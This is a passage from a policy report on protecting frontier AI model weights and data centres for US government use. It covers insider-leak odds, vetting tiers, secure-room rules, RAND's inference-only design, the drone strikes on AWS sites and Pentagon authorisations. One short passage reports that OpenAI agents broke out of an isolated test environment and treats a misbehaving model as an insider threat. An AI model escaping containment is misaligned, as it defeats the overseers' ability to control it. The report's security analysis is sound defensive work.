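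The Pentagon could test for leaks before release, for instance by planting invented facts in the training data and checking whether the model repeats them to a user who should not know them. Passing would give little reassurance beyond the questions asked, for the same reason that testers can miss a backdoor. A filter on the model's answers would help a little but would struggle to catch paraphrases.

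Training also increases the number of insiders. Company engineers have to prepare the data, monitor the training run and investigate problems, and they may need to read some of the material to do it.

### How few people should be able to reach the weights?

RAND's experts could not agree on whether the number of people with access to the weights has to fall to the low tens. The strongest case for a small number is a calculation that Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris in 2024. He argued that no chief executive has 50 employees who are each at least 98% certain not to steal weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if 50 employees were each 98% certain not to, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. He said that hundreds of people had access at the time, even at the companies that took security most seriously.

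The result depends heavily on the 98%.

| People with full access | Chance of a leak if each is 98% reliable | Chance of a leak if each is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |

For government staff in general, assuming that only 98% would not leak looks too pessimistic. If 2% of even a million cleared people leaked, there would be 20,000 leakers, far more than have ever appeared in court, though some are never caught. But Nevo was describing people whom a state might target with bribes or threats, and there is no good data on how many of them would hold out. Under either assumption, going from 200 people to 20 cuts the risk a great deal, so the argument for fewer people doesn't depend on the exact figure.

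Companies need many of the people with access to model weights, including developers, infrastructure engineers and researchers who study how models work. RAND therefore suggests giving people different levels of access. At SL3, up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits what comes out, up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. Making a full copy would also need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Everyone else would use the model without being able to read its weights.

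Limiting access to the weights should be easier for a government site than for a company, because the site mostly runs a finished model and very few of its staff need to touch the weights. Far more people need the documents and the model's answers, and the risk there looks more like the Teixeira leak, in which one person with ordinary access took a little at a time.

### The SL5 Standard's answer

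Thiergart and colleagues propose giving every position in an AI company one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), based on how close it comes to the protected models. SenL-1 covers basic corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights. Checks and obligations increase with the level.

| Level | Checks | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Baseline vetting, periodic criminal record checks and account audits, with rescreening every 18 months at SenL-1 | A standard confidentiality agreement, and acceptance of monitoring |
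| SenL-3 | Deeper vetting and closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and with referees | Notice of travel, acceptance of dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring, rescreening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after they leave |

Two further rules limit what any one person can do. Dual authorisation requires two people to approve sensitive commands, and one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian for any operation on the weights. The draft suggests enforcing this with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. Two-person integrity requires two authorised people to be present in the red areas at all times.

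How much a second person helps depends on whether the two could collude. With 50 people who are each 98% reliable, the chance that at least one would steal the weights is about 64%, and the chance that at least two would is about 26%. Two disloyal people would also have to discover each other and end up on the same task. If the company assigns pairs at random, the chance that both people in a particular pair are disloyal is one in 2,500. A state that had recruited both could introduce them, which is a good reason to rotate the pairs, as the general US guidance on this control also recommends.

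A two-person rule works only if the second person pays attention and understands the work, and Microsoft's escorts often did not understand it. At Otis, a rule against working alone would have made it much harder to print documents at night and carry them out. However, dual authorisation cannot cover ordinary reading, because no agency could have two people approve every question an analyst asks. These rules therefore protect a model's weights far better than its answers.

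The draft's escort rule also looks unworkable as written. Anyone without SenL-5 status, including SenL-4 staff, needs a continuous escort from a SenL-5 holder inside the red areas. Every computer with access to protected information has to be in a red area, so, taken literally, the rule means an ordinary researcher using one would need an escort all day. The company would have to either promote most of its researchers to SenL-5, which defeats the purpose of a small top tier, or employ many SenL-5 staff as escorts. Presumably a later version will allow something in between.

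The draft also counts a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider. That worry has become more concrete since March. In July 2026, according to the evaluator METR, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment meant to isolate them.

### Privacy, hiring and trust

Under private vetting, applicants would fill in a long questionnaire modelled on the government's clearance form, but the company could check the answers only against sources open to a private employer. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the strongest states. They suggest companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or a new law.

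Government help would improve the checks, especially against applicants planted by a foreign service, but it would not be enough. Teixeira had passed the government's own vetting, which assesses a person's past, and he began leaking within about eight months of receiving his clearance.

The legal objections are mostly about monitoring after hiring. Thiergart and colleagues list privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where many AI companies are based, as unresolved obstacles. Personnel files are useful because resentment and conflicts at work precede some insider crimes, but most people who quarrel with a manager are not about to steal anything. A company that searched for disgruntled staff could easily end up watching union organisers and people who complain about safety. US government guidance calls for lawyers and privacy officials to take part in such monitoring, which seems the minimum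 safeguard.

Hiring may be the harder constraint. The draft has no agreed equivalent check for people without US citizenship or staff in foreign offices, and AI companies would lose many of their best researchers if they excluded them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protection against capable states to require intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication, which they describe as major trade-offs for the organisation. A researcher with several job offers can avoid these measures by choosing a less secure employer. If only the most careful company adopts the rules, people who resign will take some of its knowledge with them.

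The objection about trust is weaker than it first appears, at least for government sites, where staff already accept clearances and monitored computers. The colleagues who protected Teixeira trusted one another but lacked confidence in what the security office would do with a report. The occasional integrity tests that RAND suggests at SL4, in which an employer secretly checks whether staff behave honestly, could reduce that confidence further, since people who expect traps are less likely to volunteer a doubt about a friend or a mistake of their own.

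## Can an AI data centre be protected like a secure room?

Rules about who may go near a model work only if the building can keep everyone else out. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), issued in 2010, sets detailed standards for how agencies build and run sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which hold the country's most closely guarded intelligence. The SL5 Standard proposes using much of ICD 705 for AI. But the directive mainly covers rooms where people read, talk and store documents, and a large AI data centre is more like a factory.

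### What a secure room must have

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) treats the walls, floor, ceiling, windows and doors as one continuous perimeter that must resist forced entry and show visible traces of secret entry. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the building instructions. A SCIF has only one main door, and any others need approval or a safety reason. Builders must keep openings for pipes, ducts and cables to a minimum, bring electricity in at a single point, and normally put bars or grilles across any duct opening larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of letter paper.

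While the room is in use, an automated entry system has to check at least two things, such as a badge and a PIN. When it is empty, the main door needs an approved combination lock and the alarm has to be on. How fast guards must respond depends on what an intruder would find:

- **Closed storage**, where staff lock all the secret material in approved safes before they leave, allows 15 minutes.
- **Open storage**, where the material stays out, allows five minutes, or 15 if the room has another layer of protection around it.

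That outer layer, called security in depth, can be a fenced compound with a controlled gate, a building with its own access controls, or a military base. It is compulsory for SCIFs outside the United States. Rooms where people discuss secrets also need soundproofing. The suggested wall has three layers of wallboard and sound-absorbing filling.

The official who accredits the SCIF can approve a substitute for a required security measure if it protects at least as well. If no substitute does, the agency needs a waiver, and other agencies no longer have to accept the room as it is.

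Nearly all of these specifications aim to stop people from seeing, overhearing or intercepting secrets, and to detect anyone who breaks in. Keeping the work going is a lesser concern, because losing power for a day is mostly an inconvenience for an office. An AI data centre can't operate without power.

### Heat, power and repairs

A server that answers questions around the clock must keep the model weights in memory, and it can't be locked in a safe at night. A machine hall would therefore presumably count as open storage, which has stricter rules.

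Removing heat is the hardest part of putting a data centre inside a sealed perimeter. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a 100-megawatt data centre, modest by the standards of AI companies, has to remove 100 megawatts of heat continuously. Cooling it with air that warmed by 15°C on the way through would take about 5,500 cubic metres of air a second. At five metres a second, the inlets would have to cover about 1,100 square metres, or four tennis courts, and the outlets somewhat more. Bars could cover openings that large, but the wall could hardly be called continuous.

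Water can carry away the same heat through much smaller openings. If it warmed by 10°C, about 2.4 tonnes a second would be enough. At two metres a second, that flow would need pipes with a total cross-section of about 1.2 square metres in each direction. A water-cooled hall can therefore come much closer to meeting ICD 705 than an air-cooled one. With a heat exchanger at the boundary, the water inside never leaves, and the crews who maintain the pumps and cooling towers never need to enter the hall.

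The rule on electricity conflicts with reliability. A single entry point for power is easier to guard, but operators want at least two separate supplies so that one fault can't shut down the data centre.

AI data centres need frequent repairs, which bring people inside. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the standards agency NIST by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), describes AI data centres so dense that hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. At one failure an hour, with two people spending an hour on each, repairs would take 48 hours of staff time a day, not including time spent inspecting new parts or destroying old ones, which may hold data. Larger changes are more disruptive. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires construction workers who enter a working SCIF to have clearances or escorts, though a temporary barrier can reduce the need for escorts. A site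 that replaces its chips every few years would do best to refit one walled-off hall at a time.

How much the repairs matter depends on what the site does. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and one server of eight chips fails every hour. After a month without repairs, about 5,800 chips, or 6%, would be idle. A site used only to answer questions could tolerate this loss and open the hall once a month. Training is easier to disrupt because thousands of chips work on one calculation, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that a single failed machine can halt a run lasting weeks.

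A classified machine hall is still possible. Los Alamos runs Venado's 2,560 AI chips on a classified network. But IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, describes frontier systems as running on hundreds of thousands of chips. Experience with halls like Los Alamos's may not carry over to sites with at least 40 times as many chips.

### Where the existing rules stop fitting

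Three works published in 2026 looked for the gaps in more detail, focusing more on the machines than on the walls. This makes sense because a secure room is designed to keep out threats from outside, while much of what could go wrong in an AI data centre happens on networks inside it.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, surveys the most widely used general security standards, including NIST's catalogue of controls and ISO 27001. It examines where their assumptions fail in a data centre that trains frontier models and has a single owner and user. Ordinary security tools inspect traffic as it enters or leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips, on connections that offer nowhere to inspect it and at speeds that would overwhelm most monitoring tools.

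The foundation also highlighted checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model's weights that operators save so that they can resume training after a failure. These copies are portable, and existing standards don't protect them well enough. This matters less to a government that only runs a finished model, but it would matter a great deal if the Pentagon goes ahead with training on classified data. The foundation also found that data centre standards rarely require enough protection against stray signals (TEMPEST) outside classified work, so the secure-room rules are stronger on this point.

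Guo and Tomlinson compared an AI data centre with a scientific supercomputer part by part (computing, storage, user access and management), because NIST had already analysed the threats to supercomputers and written controls for them. User access differs most. A supercomputer serves a limited group of scientists, while an AI service takes in a stream of questions from many users, fetches documents from elsewhere and has to log it all. Guo and Tomlinson also note that some defective chips pass factory tests and occasionally produce wrong results without reporting an error, so a strange answer might come from a bad chip, a bad model or an attacker.

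Both studies single out the management network. Each server has a small separate computer that lets administrators restart it, update its built-in software and check its temperature remotely. This computer works even when the server's main software is off. The foundation recommends giving the management network the highest level of protection, because a compromise there could spread across the whole cluster. Guarding the door would not stop that spread, so the site needs barriers between parts of its network as well as inside its building.

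NIST's draft leaves out most of the periphery. It excludes the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff, which a separate effort will cover. NIST's guidelines also don't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. Public comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026. Guo and Tomlinson, the foundation and IAPS agree that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres. The foundation wants to adapt existing catalogues, which would be quicker than starting afresh. IAPS adds that designing security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option.

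Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, doubt that adaptation can go far enough. Their work is a short presentation, hosted by MIT, that applies a system-safety method called STPA. Engineers using STPA begin with the losses they can't accept, then work out which parts of the system control those outcomes and what each part must never do. Comer and Young listed the steps in running an AI data centre, removed every step and feature it could do without, and set limits on the parts that remained. They ended up with five choices:

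| Topic | Choice | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Service that tolerates delays and interruptions | Instant answers at all hours |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Updates and links to other systems |
| Design | Custom and single-purpose | Cheap standard equipment |
| Materials | Few physical deliveries | Quick replacement of parts |
| People | As few as possible on site | Hands-on repair |

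They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential. The slides report no test of the resulting design, and two people's judgement about which features a data centre can do without is debatable. Still, their choices address the problems above more directly than thicker walls would, because if almost nobody enters and almost nothing arrives, there is much less to check at the perimeter.

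### Zones and enclaves in the SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues follow the secure-room model more closely. They base their red zones on selected parts of ICD 705, and say that it may need updating, with extra rules for AI data centres. A company that fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys needs less of the standard than one that also worries about sabotage or stolen research ideas. Soundproofing, for example, makes sense around offices where researchers talk, but much less around a noisy data hall where hardly anybody does, although the draft includes it for all red zones.

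Each red zone is fully enclosed, with motion sensors inside and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Alarm response times are the same as for a SCIF, at five and 15 minutes. Every entrance needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors, identity checks and sensors that detect a second person following the first. Such a vestibule would have physically stopped staff at Otis air base from following each other inside. The requirement will be hardest to meet at the loading dock, because a rack of AI servers can weigh more than a tonne.

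The weights stay in the smaller weight enclaves, behind the cap on outgoing data. Each enclave must fit in one building. A company can have several, but no network may connect them directly, so data too large for the cap must travel between them on encrypted drives. Only tested and signed code runs inside, and nobody may write programs there interactively.

The single-building rule could be very expensive for companies that train models. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres by dedicated fibre so that they can train one model together, which gets around the limits on power and cooling at any single site. Under the SL5 Standard, a courier would have to replace the fibre. A courier who carries 100 terabytes a day moves as much data as a line running at 9 gigabits per second, so the obstacle is delay rather than volume. The sites would exchange results once a day, but current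 methods need them to do so almost continuously. Thiergart and colleagues admit that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule and ask for other ideas.

The rule would barely affect a government that only runs finished models. Each site would have its own copy of the weights, so its chips would never need to communicate with those at another site. The drawback is that each site adds another copy to guard.

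### RAND's inference-only data centre

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a building used only to run trained models, and claimed it could meet SL5. The design is based on three ideas.

Strict partitioning divides the system into parts that can exchange data only through a few controlled channels, so an intruder in one part can't move freely into the others. Data diodes make some of those channels one-way, so an AI data centre that uses them would presumably have one link for questions and another for answers, with separate checks on each.

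Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a component does what its designers specified for every possible input. Testing can't achieve this, because a component that reads a 64-bit message could receive about 18 billion billion different messages, and a machine trying a billion a second would need nearly 600 years to test them all. Engineers can usually prove things only about small, simple components, which is one reason RAND wants to leave out every feature the site doesn't need. A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down, and it assumes the hardware works as described. It would not reveal a chip altered at the factory or a backdoor already in a developer's model.

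RAND states that these data centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies". It also acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer, who works at RAND, made very similar choices in March, so the two proposals probably do not independently support each other.

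Limited connectivity would disrupt a classified site less than most sites, because a classified site is already cut off from the internet. The disruption would be greater if users want agents that read email and operate other programs, as the Pentagon's users do.

Fixed software is the bigger sacrifice. It would rule out the filter updates that OpenAI makes to its classified deployment. It would also leave users behind the leading models, by six months on average if a site changed its software once a year and installed the best model available each time. Fixed software is hard to reconcile with RAND's own seven-day limit for critical security fixes. The designers could reasonably reply that a minimal system with almost no connections has fewer flaws and fewer ways to exploit them, but an accrediting official would have to agree.

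Emergency response is a surprising recommendation, because a site that allowed delays and interruptions in its service, as in Comer and Young's version, would not suit people handling a disaster. Either RAND expects better availability or it is thinking of planning work that can wait.

### Why RAND now thinks SL5 is within reach

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 might be about five years away. Two years later it says at least one kind of SL5 facility can use existing technology. The threat hasn't become easier to stop, and the security goals have grown. Nevo's later proposal for a national sprint, published by the think tank IFP, covers malicious changes and sabotage as well as theft.

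Most of the difference comes from scope. The 2024 report covered protecting weights throughout an AI company, where researchers train models, write new code every day and need to look inside the weights. The 2026 design protects a finished model in a purpose-built site with hardly any staff. It leaves out the activities that made SL5 look impossible, so its users get slower updates and fewer features.

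RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, which means that the parts exist but the complete system is still unproven. Security systems often fail at integration. Current AI chips are another weak point, because makers generally don't design them to resist physical attack. A sealed building with few visitors can partly make up for this by keeping attackers away from the chips, but it can't protect against tampering before delivery.

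So the optimism seems justified for a government that wants a finished model on a classified network and will accept an inconvenient service. We can infer little from this about whether an AI company could reach SL5 while developing new models, which is the SL5 Task Force's goal.

### The drone strikes in the Gulf

All these designs assume an enemy who wants to get in, rather than one who wants to destroy the building. On 1 March 2026, early in the Iran war, drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS said that two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landed near a third in Bahrain (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused more damage. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's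 Hardware) reported that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure, and that the Uptime Institute, a data centre research body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider. The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

The guards, fences, cameras and alarms were irrelevant, because Amazon had installed them to keep out intruders. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, a meaningful distance apart but all within 100 kilometres of each other, so that if one fails, the others can take over. This backup arrangement failed because two of the three zones in the Emirates went down together.

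That arrangement works well against fires and power cuts, which rarely hit two places at once. If each zone had an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance of losing two or more of the three would be about 0.03%. In a war the failures are no longer independent, because an enemy who can reach one zone can usually reach another 50 kilometres away. The chance of losing both may then be nearly as high as the chance of losing one. Having one contractor maintain every layer of defence creates the same weakness.

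On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirates zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to several zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The first accounts had mentioned only one damaged site there, so either they understated the damage or more followed. Customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*). The Emirates are now reportedly considering underground data centres (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*).

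If a government AI service lost a site, the model would survive because the developer has other copies, but the document store, the logs and the users' saved work might exist nowhere else. Replacing a hall full of AI chips could also take many months. A second site several hundred kilometres away would solve most of this, but it would require paying for spare capacity and guarding another set of secrets, so the added protection against bombs would come with a greater risk of spying.

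### Power and cooling as targets

An attacker can stop the servers without attacking them directly. Guo and Tomlinson note that attacks on the control systems for power and cooling can shut down an AI service, and IAPS warns that an adversary could tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation. ICD 705 offers little protection here because the power and cooling plant is normally outside the secure perimeter.

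Leaving the cooling plant outside the hall is still the right choice because it keeps many people and deliveries out. But the operator has to treat the plant as critical. Its control systems should have no network path to the servers or the internet, and a one-way link can supply temperature readings if staff in the hall need them. Cooling crews also need some vetting because they can shut down the service even if they never see a secret.

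Stored fuel and water can keep a site running when outside supplies fail, though not for as long as one might hope. A 100-megawatt site uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a day's supply would be about 600,000 litres, or 20 large tanker trucks. A week without the grid would take 140 trucks, assuming the roads were open. An hour's worth of cooling water would be about 8,600 cubic metres, more than three Olympic swimming pools. A government site could instead keep a small part of its chips running for the most urgent users. Cutting the load to 5% would make one day's fuel last nearly three weeks.

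### Commercial data centres on federal land

The government owns a great deal of guarded land and wants AI companies to build on it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Defense and Energy departments, among others, to make sites available for large private data centres. The Energy Department then named four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The main attraction is that companies can build quickly there, because the sites have space and often good access to power.

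Putting a secure hall on a military installation or government compound could also improve security. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center accepts such a site as security in depth if it has its own American response force. The hall could then use the simpler wall and the 15-minute alarm response. An intruder would also have to pass the outer gate before reaching the building.

But the outer gate is only one layer, and a commercial tenant brings its own staff, suppliers and remote connections. The landlord's guards don't check the software that a cloud company installs or the contractors who administer it from another state. A data centre that mostly serves private customers would also have no reason to follow ICD 705, regardless of its location. The tenant would create a risk for the host site too, because construction crews and equipment deliveries would pass through a site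 that used to admit far fewer people. A separate gate and fence for the tenant would reduce that risk.

Building on federal land helps least against an air attack. A military base may have better defences than a business park, but it may have been on an enemy's target list long before the data centre was built.

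## Who approves these systems, and do the checks find the faults?

For a US military system, one named official decides whether the building, network, suppliers and staff are good enough taken together, and grants or refuses an authorisation to operate (ATO). The room needs its own approval, such as ICD 705 accreditation for a SCIF.

### The authorisation to operate

The Pentagon has long used the Risk Management Framework, described in the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022). In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. A chart in the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches the phases of the new process to the steps of the old one.

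| Old steps | What happens | New phase |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare, categorise, select | The owner works out how much harm a breach would do and chooses safeguards to match | Design |
| Implement | The builders put the safeguards in | Build |
| Assess | Assessors test whether the safeguards work | Test |
| Authorise | The authorising official weighs the remaining risk and decides | Onboard |
| Monitor | Staff watch for changes and new weaknesses | Operations |

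A system can have faults and still be approved. The official decides whether the risk to operations, people and the country is acceptable, according to DAU's *Cybersecurity and Risk Management Framework*, training material from the Pentagon's acquisition university. The official can grant a full authorization to operate (ATO), grant one with conditions, allow a temporary run for testing only, or refuse.

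Weaknesses that still need fixing go into a "plan of action and milestones", which normally gives each one a remedy and a date. An authorization to operate (ATO) can therefore cover a system with dozens of known faults. The plan is itself sensitive, because a spy who obtained it would have a list of unfixed faults.

Under Department of Defense rules issued in 2014, one part of the department normally accepts another's authorisation and must document any refusal. The 2022 instruction also covers this practice, called reciprocity. Reciprocity avoids a lot of repeated testing, but one official's mistake can spread to every office that relies on the decision.

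MeriTalk reported that officials had spent months promising to "blow up" the old framework. The main change is a greater reliance on continuous authorisation. Under the old approach, an official approves a system, then reviews it after a set period or a major change. With continuous authorisation, the official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the team can then release updates without separate approval for each. Automated dashboards track the risk, and a watch officer can disconnect a system that becomes too dangerous.

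### ChatGPT's route to GenAI.mil

ChatGPT's admission to GenAI.mil shows how long approval can take even for unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the project on 9 February. In June an OpenAI official expected ChatGPT to go live there in early July, but it opened on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement.

A former defence official who had worked on such tests told Tucker the process was "arduous". DISA, the Pentagon's IT agency, builds the environment in which the model will run, separate from the commercial service. That involves finding computing capacity, keeping track of users and their security conditions, assembling the data the model will use, and anticipating what people will ask. The National Security Agency meanwhile looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

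The seven months therefore included a lot of construction as well as testing, so a later version of ChatGPT should get through faster. If every new model took that long, users would always be at least half a year behind.

ChatGPT and Grok both received IL5 accreditation, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026). That accreditation does not certify that a model's answers are right or that nobody tampered with its training. DefenseScoop noted in February that the Pentagon's announcement about ChatGPT had not addressed data leakage or factual errors. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also warned in June about the workforce's use of commercial AI, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*.

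### The Army's "very high risk" network

The best public example of an authorising official's findings concerns the Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform (NGC2), which links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and runs applications, some of which use AI, from many companies. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract for a prototype in 2025, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. Anduril said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

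On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo on its security. Breaking Defense obtained it, and Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported the details for Reuters:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job.
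- Nothing logged what users did.
- The platform hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed.
- A review of one application found 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws that still needed checking.

Chiulli concluded that an adversary could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". He also criticised the process, writing that "there seems to be a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight (quoted in Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

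The access and logging faults matter more than the number of code flaws, because many of the things scanners flag turn out to be harmless. A platform with no access limits and no logs would give every user more freedom than Jack Teixeira had at Otis air base, and an AI model connected to it could summarise everything on it for anyone who asked.

Anduril called the findings "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program" and said it had already dealt with them in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Palantir's statement may be true, but it doesn't address Chiulli's complaints about shared access rules and other companies' applications. Palantir's shares fell 7.5% on the day Reuters published its story.

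Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, first described the memo as part of "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). He later told Stone that the suppliers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. These accounts of the repairs come only from the Army and its suppliers.

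The Army didn't slow down much. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the platform's shared data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. By August the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the platform, and that the Army has excluded vendors that couldn't meet its requirements. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while staff investigated.

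In this case the check did find the faults while the system was still a prototype. But the unassessed applications were already on the platform when Chiulli wrote the memo, so the review came later than it should have. The public learned of the problem only because someone leaked the memo, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar memos exist.

### What auditors have looked at

An outside audit could settle some of this, but *Army Modernization* (2026), an August report by Congress's auditor, GAO, covered cost and schedule. It found that the Army had requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2026 and hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but had no year-by-year schedule of which units would get the system and no estimate of its lifetime cost. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, neither of which concerns security.

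GAO recorded that the Army had rated both competing prototypes, Anduril's and Lockheed Martin's, as having low technical risk, but the official responsible for security called Anduril's platform very high risk. Both ratings could be reasonable, since the first is about whether the product can be built and the second about whether it is safe to use, but a decision-maker who saw only the first would be misled. GAO also noted that Army testers plan to review the system's vulnerabilities at later events.

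The Pentagon inspector general's reports of December 2025 dealt with messaging apps rather than AI.

Experience in other industries gives some idea of how checks fail. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied how the United States enforces security rules on power companies, chemical plants, hospitals, defence contractors and others:

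- **Weak tools.** Some of the scanners used to check card payment firms missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses got certificates.
- **Too few inspectors.** The office that polices health data lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and incidents rose, and at one point had only 60.
- **Old rules.** Officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.
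- **Delay.** Federal approval of cloud services was so slow that some agencies used services that had not passed it.

### Which AI rules bind anyone?

The general rules on authorisation are mandatory for the Pentagon, and contract clauses bind its suppliers. The measures aimed at AI are mostly weaker.

| Measure | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon, by law |
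| June 2026 executive order on AI | Federal agencies |
| July 2025 AI Action Plan | Nobody, since it is a statement of policy |
| White House framework for testing frontier models, August 2026 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |

Congress's strongest leverage is funding. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the version of the defence act under debate in December 2025 would have released half of NGC2's development funds only once Congress had evidence that the system worked. That is a strong incentive, but a system can work well in an exercise and still be insecure.

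In the AI Action Plan, the administration called for high-security data centres for AI. It also wrote that the government is responsible for protecting the AI it relies on, particularly for national security, from "spurious or malicious inputs" (quoted by Mitch and colleagues). No one has to act on a plan like this until there are orders, budgets or contracts behind it.

The June executive order set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in which the government works with AI companies. Emil Michael was worried about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which he classed as "cyber weapons", and told a conference that companies had a responsibility to be careful with them (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

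In August the White House was privately working out safety measures with the companies. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", while technology firms offered ideas that would allow federal contracts to continue. In *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Tucker (2026) noted that the process could affect how companies build and use advanced AI, though many of its details are confidential. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

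Some secrecy is sensible, because a full list of tests would help developers prepare for them and attackers avoid them. But Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the review framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies got. This is awkward for the Pentagon, which also deliberately buys from open-source suppliers.

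A testing body also needs to be independent enough to report unwelcome results. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to report to it informally. That raised concerns about their independence, since the White House also wants the newest models in use.

### Four ways to enforce security

Mitch and colleagues propose four models for making AI developers secure their systems. They drew on the regimes above and 17 interviews with people in government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time.

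- **Government-enforced standards.** Congress would pass a law covering all developers of high-risk models. A regulator in the Commerce Department would inspect them, hear about serious incidents within 72 hours and fine offenders. For the worst violations, the suggested fines start at $10 million.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** Any developer whose models agencies use would need an approval like the one cloud companies already get. An accredited outside assessor would test the developer, and the approval might last two years.
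- **Industry certification.** A consortium of companies would write the standards, accredit the auditors and publish the results. Firms could choose whether to join.
- **Self-regulation with government help.** Companies would set their own rules, while the government shared intelligence and offered penetration tests and help with vetting staff.

The table gives RAND's ratings, followed by a judgement of how each model would have done against the failures at Microsoft, Anthropic and the Army.

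| Model | Security | Burden on industry | What it might have caught | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | The over-powerful key behind the Mythos leak | The Army's access and logging faults |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Weak security at a developer whose model runs in an approved cloud | Microsoft's escorts, if the assessor relied on the company's own plan |
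| Industry certification | Medium-low | Low | The Mythos key, if auditors checked vendors' permissions | Anything at a firm that stayed out |
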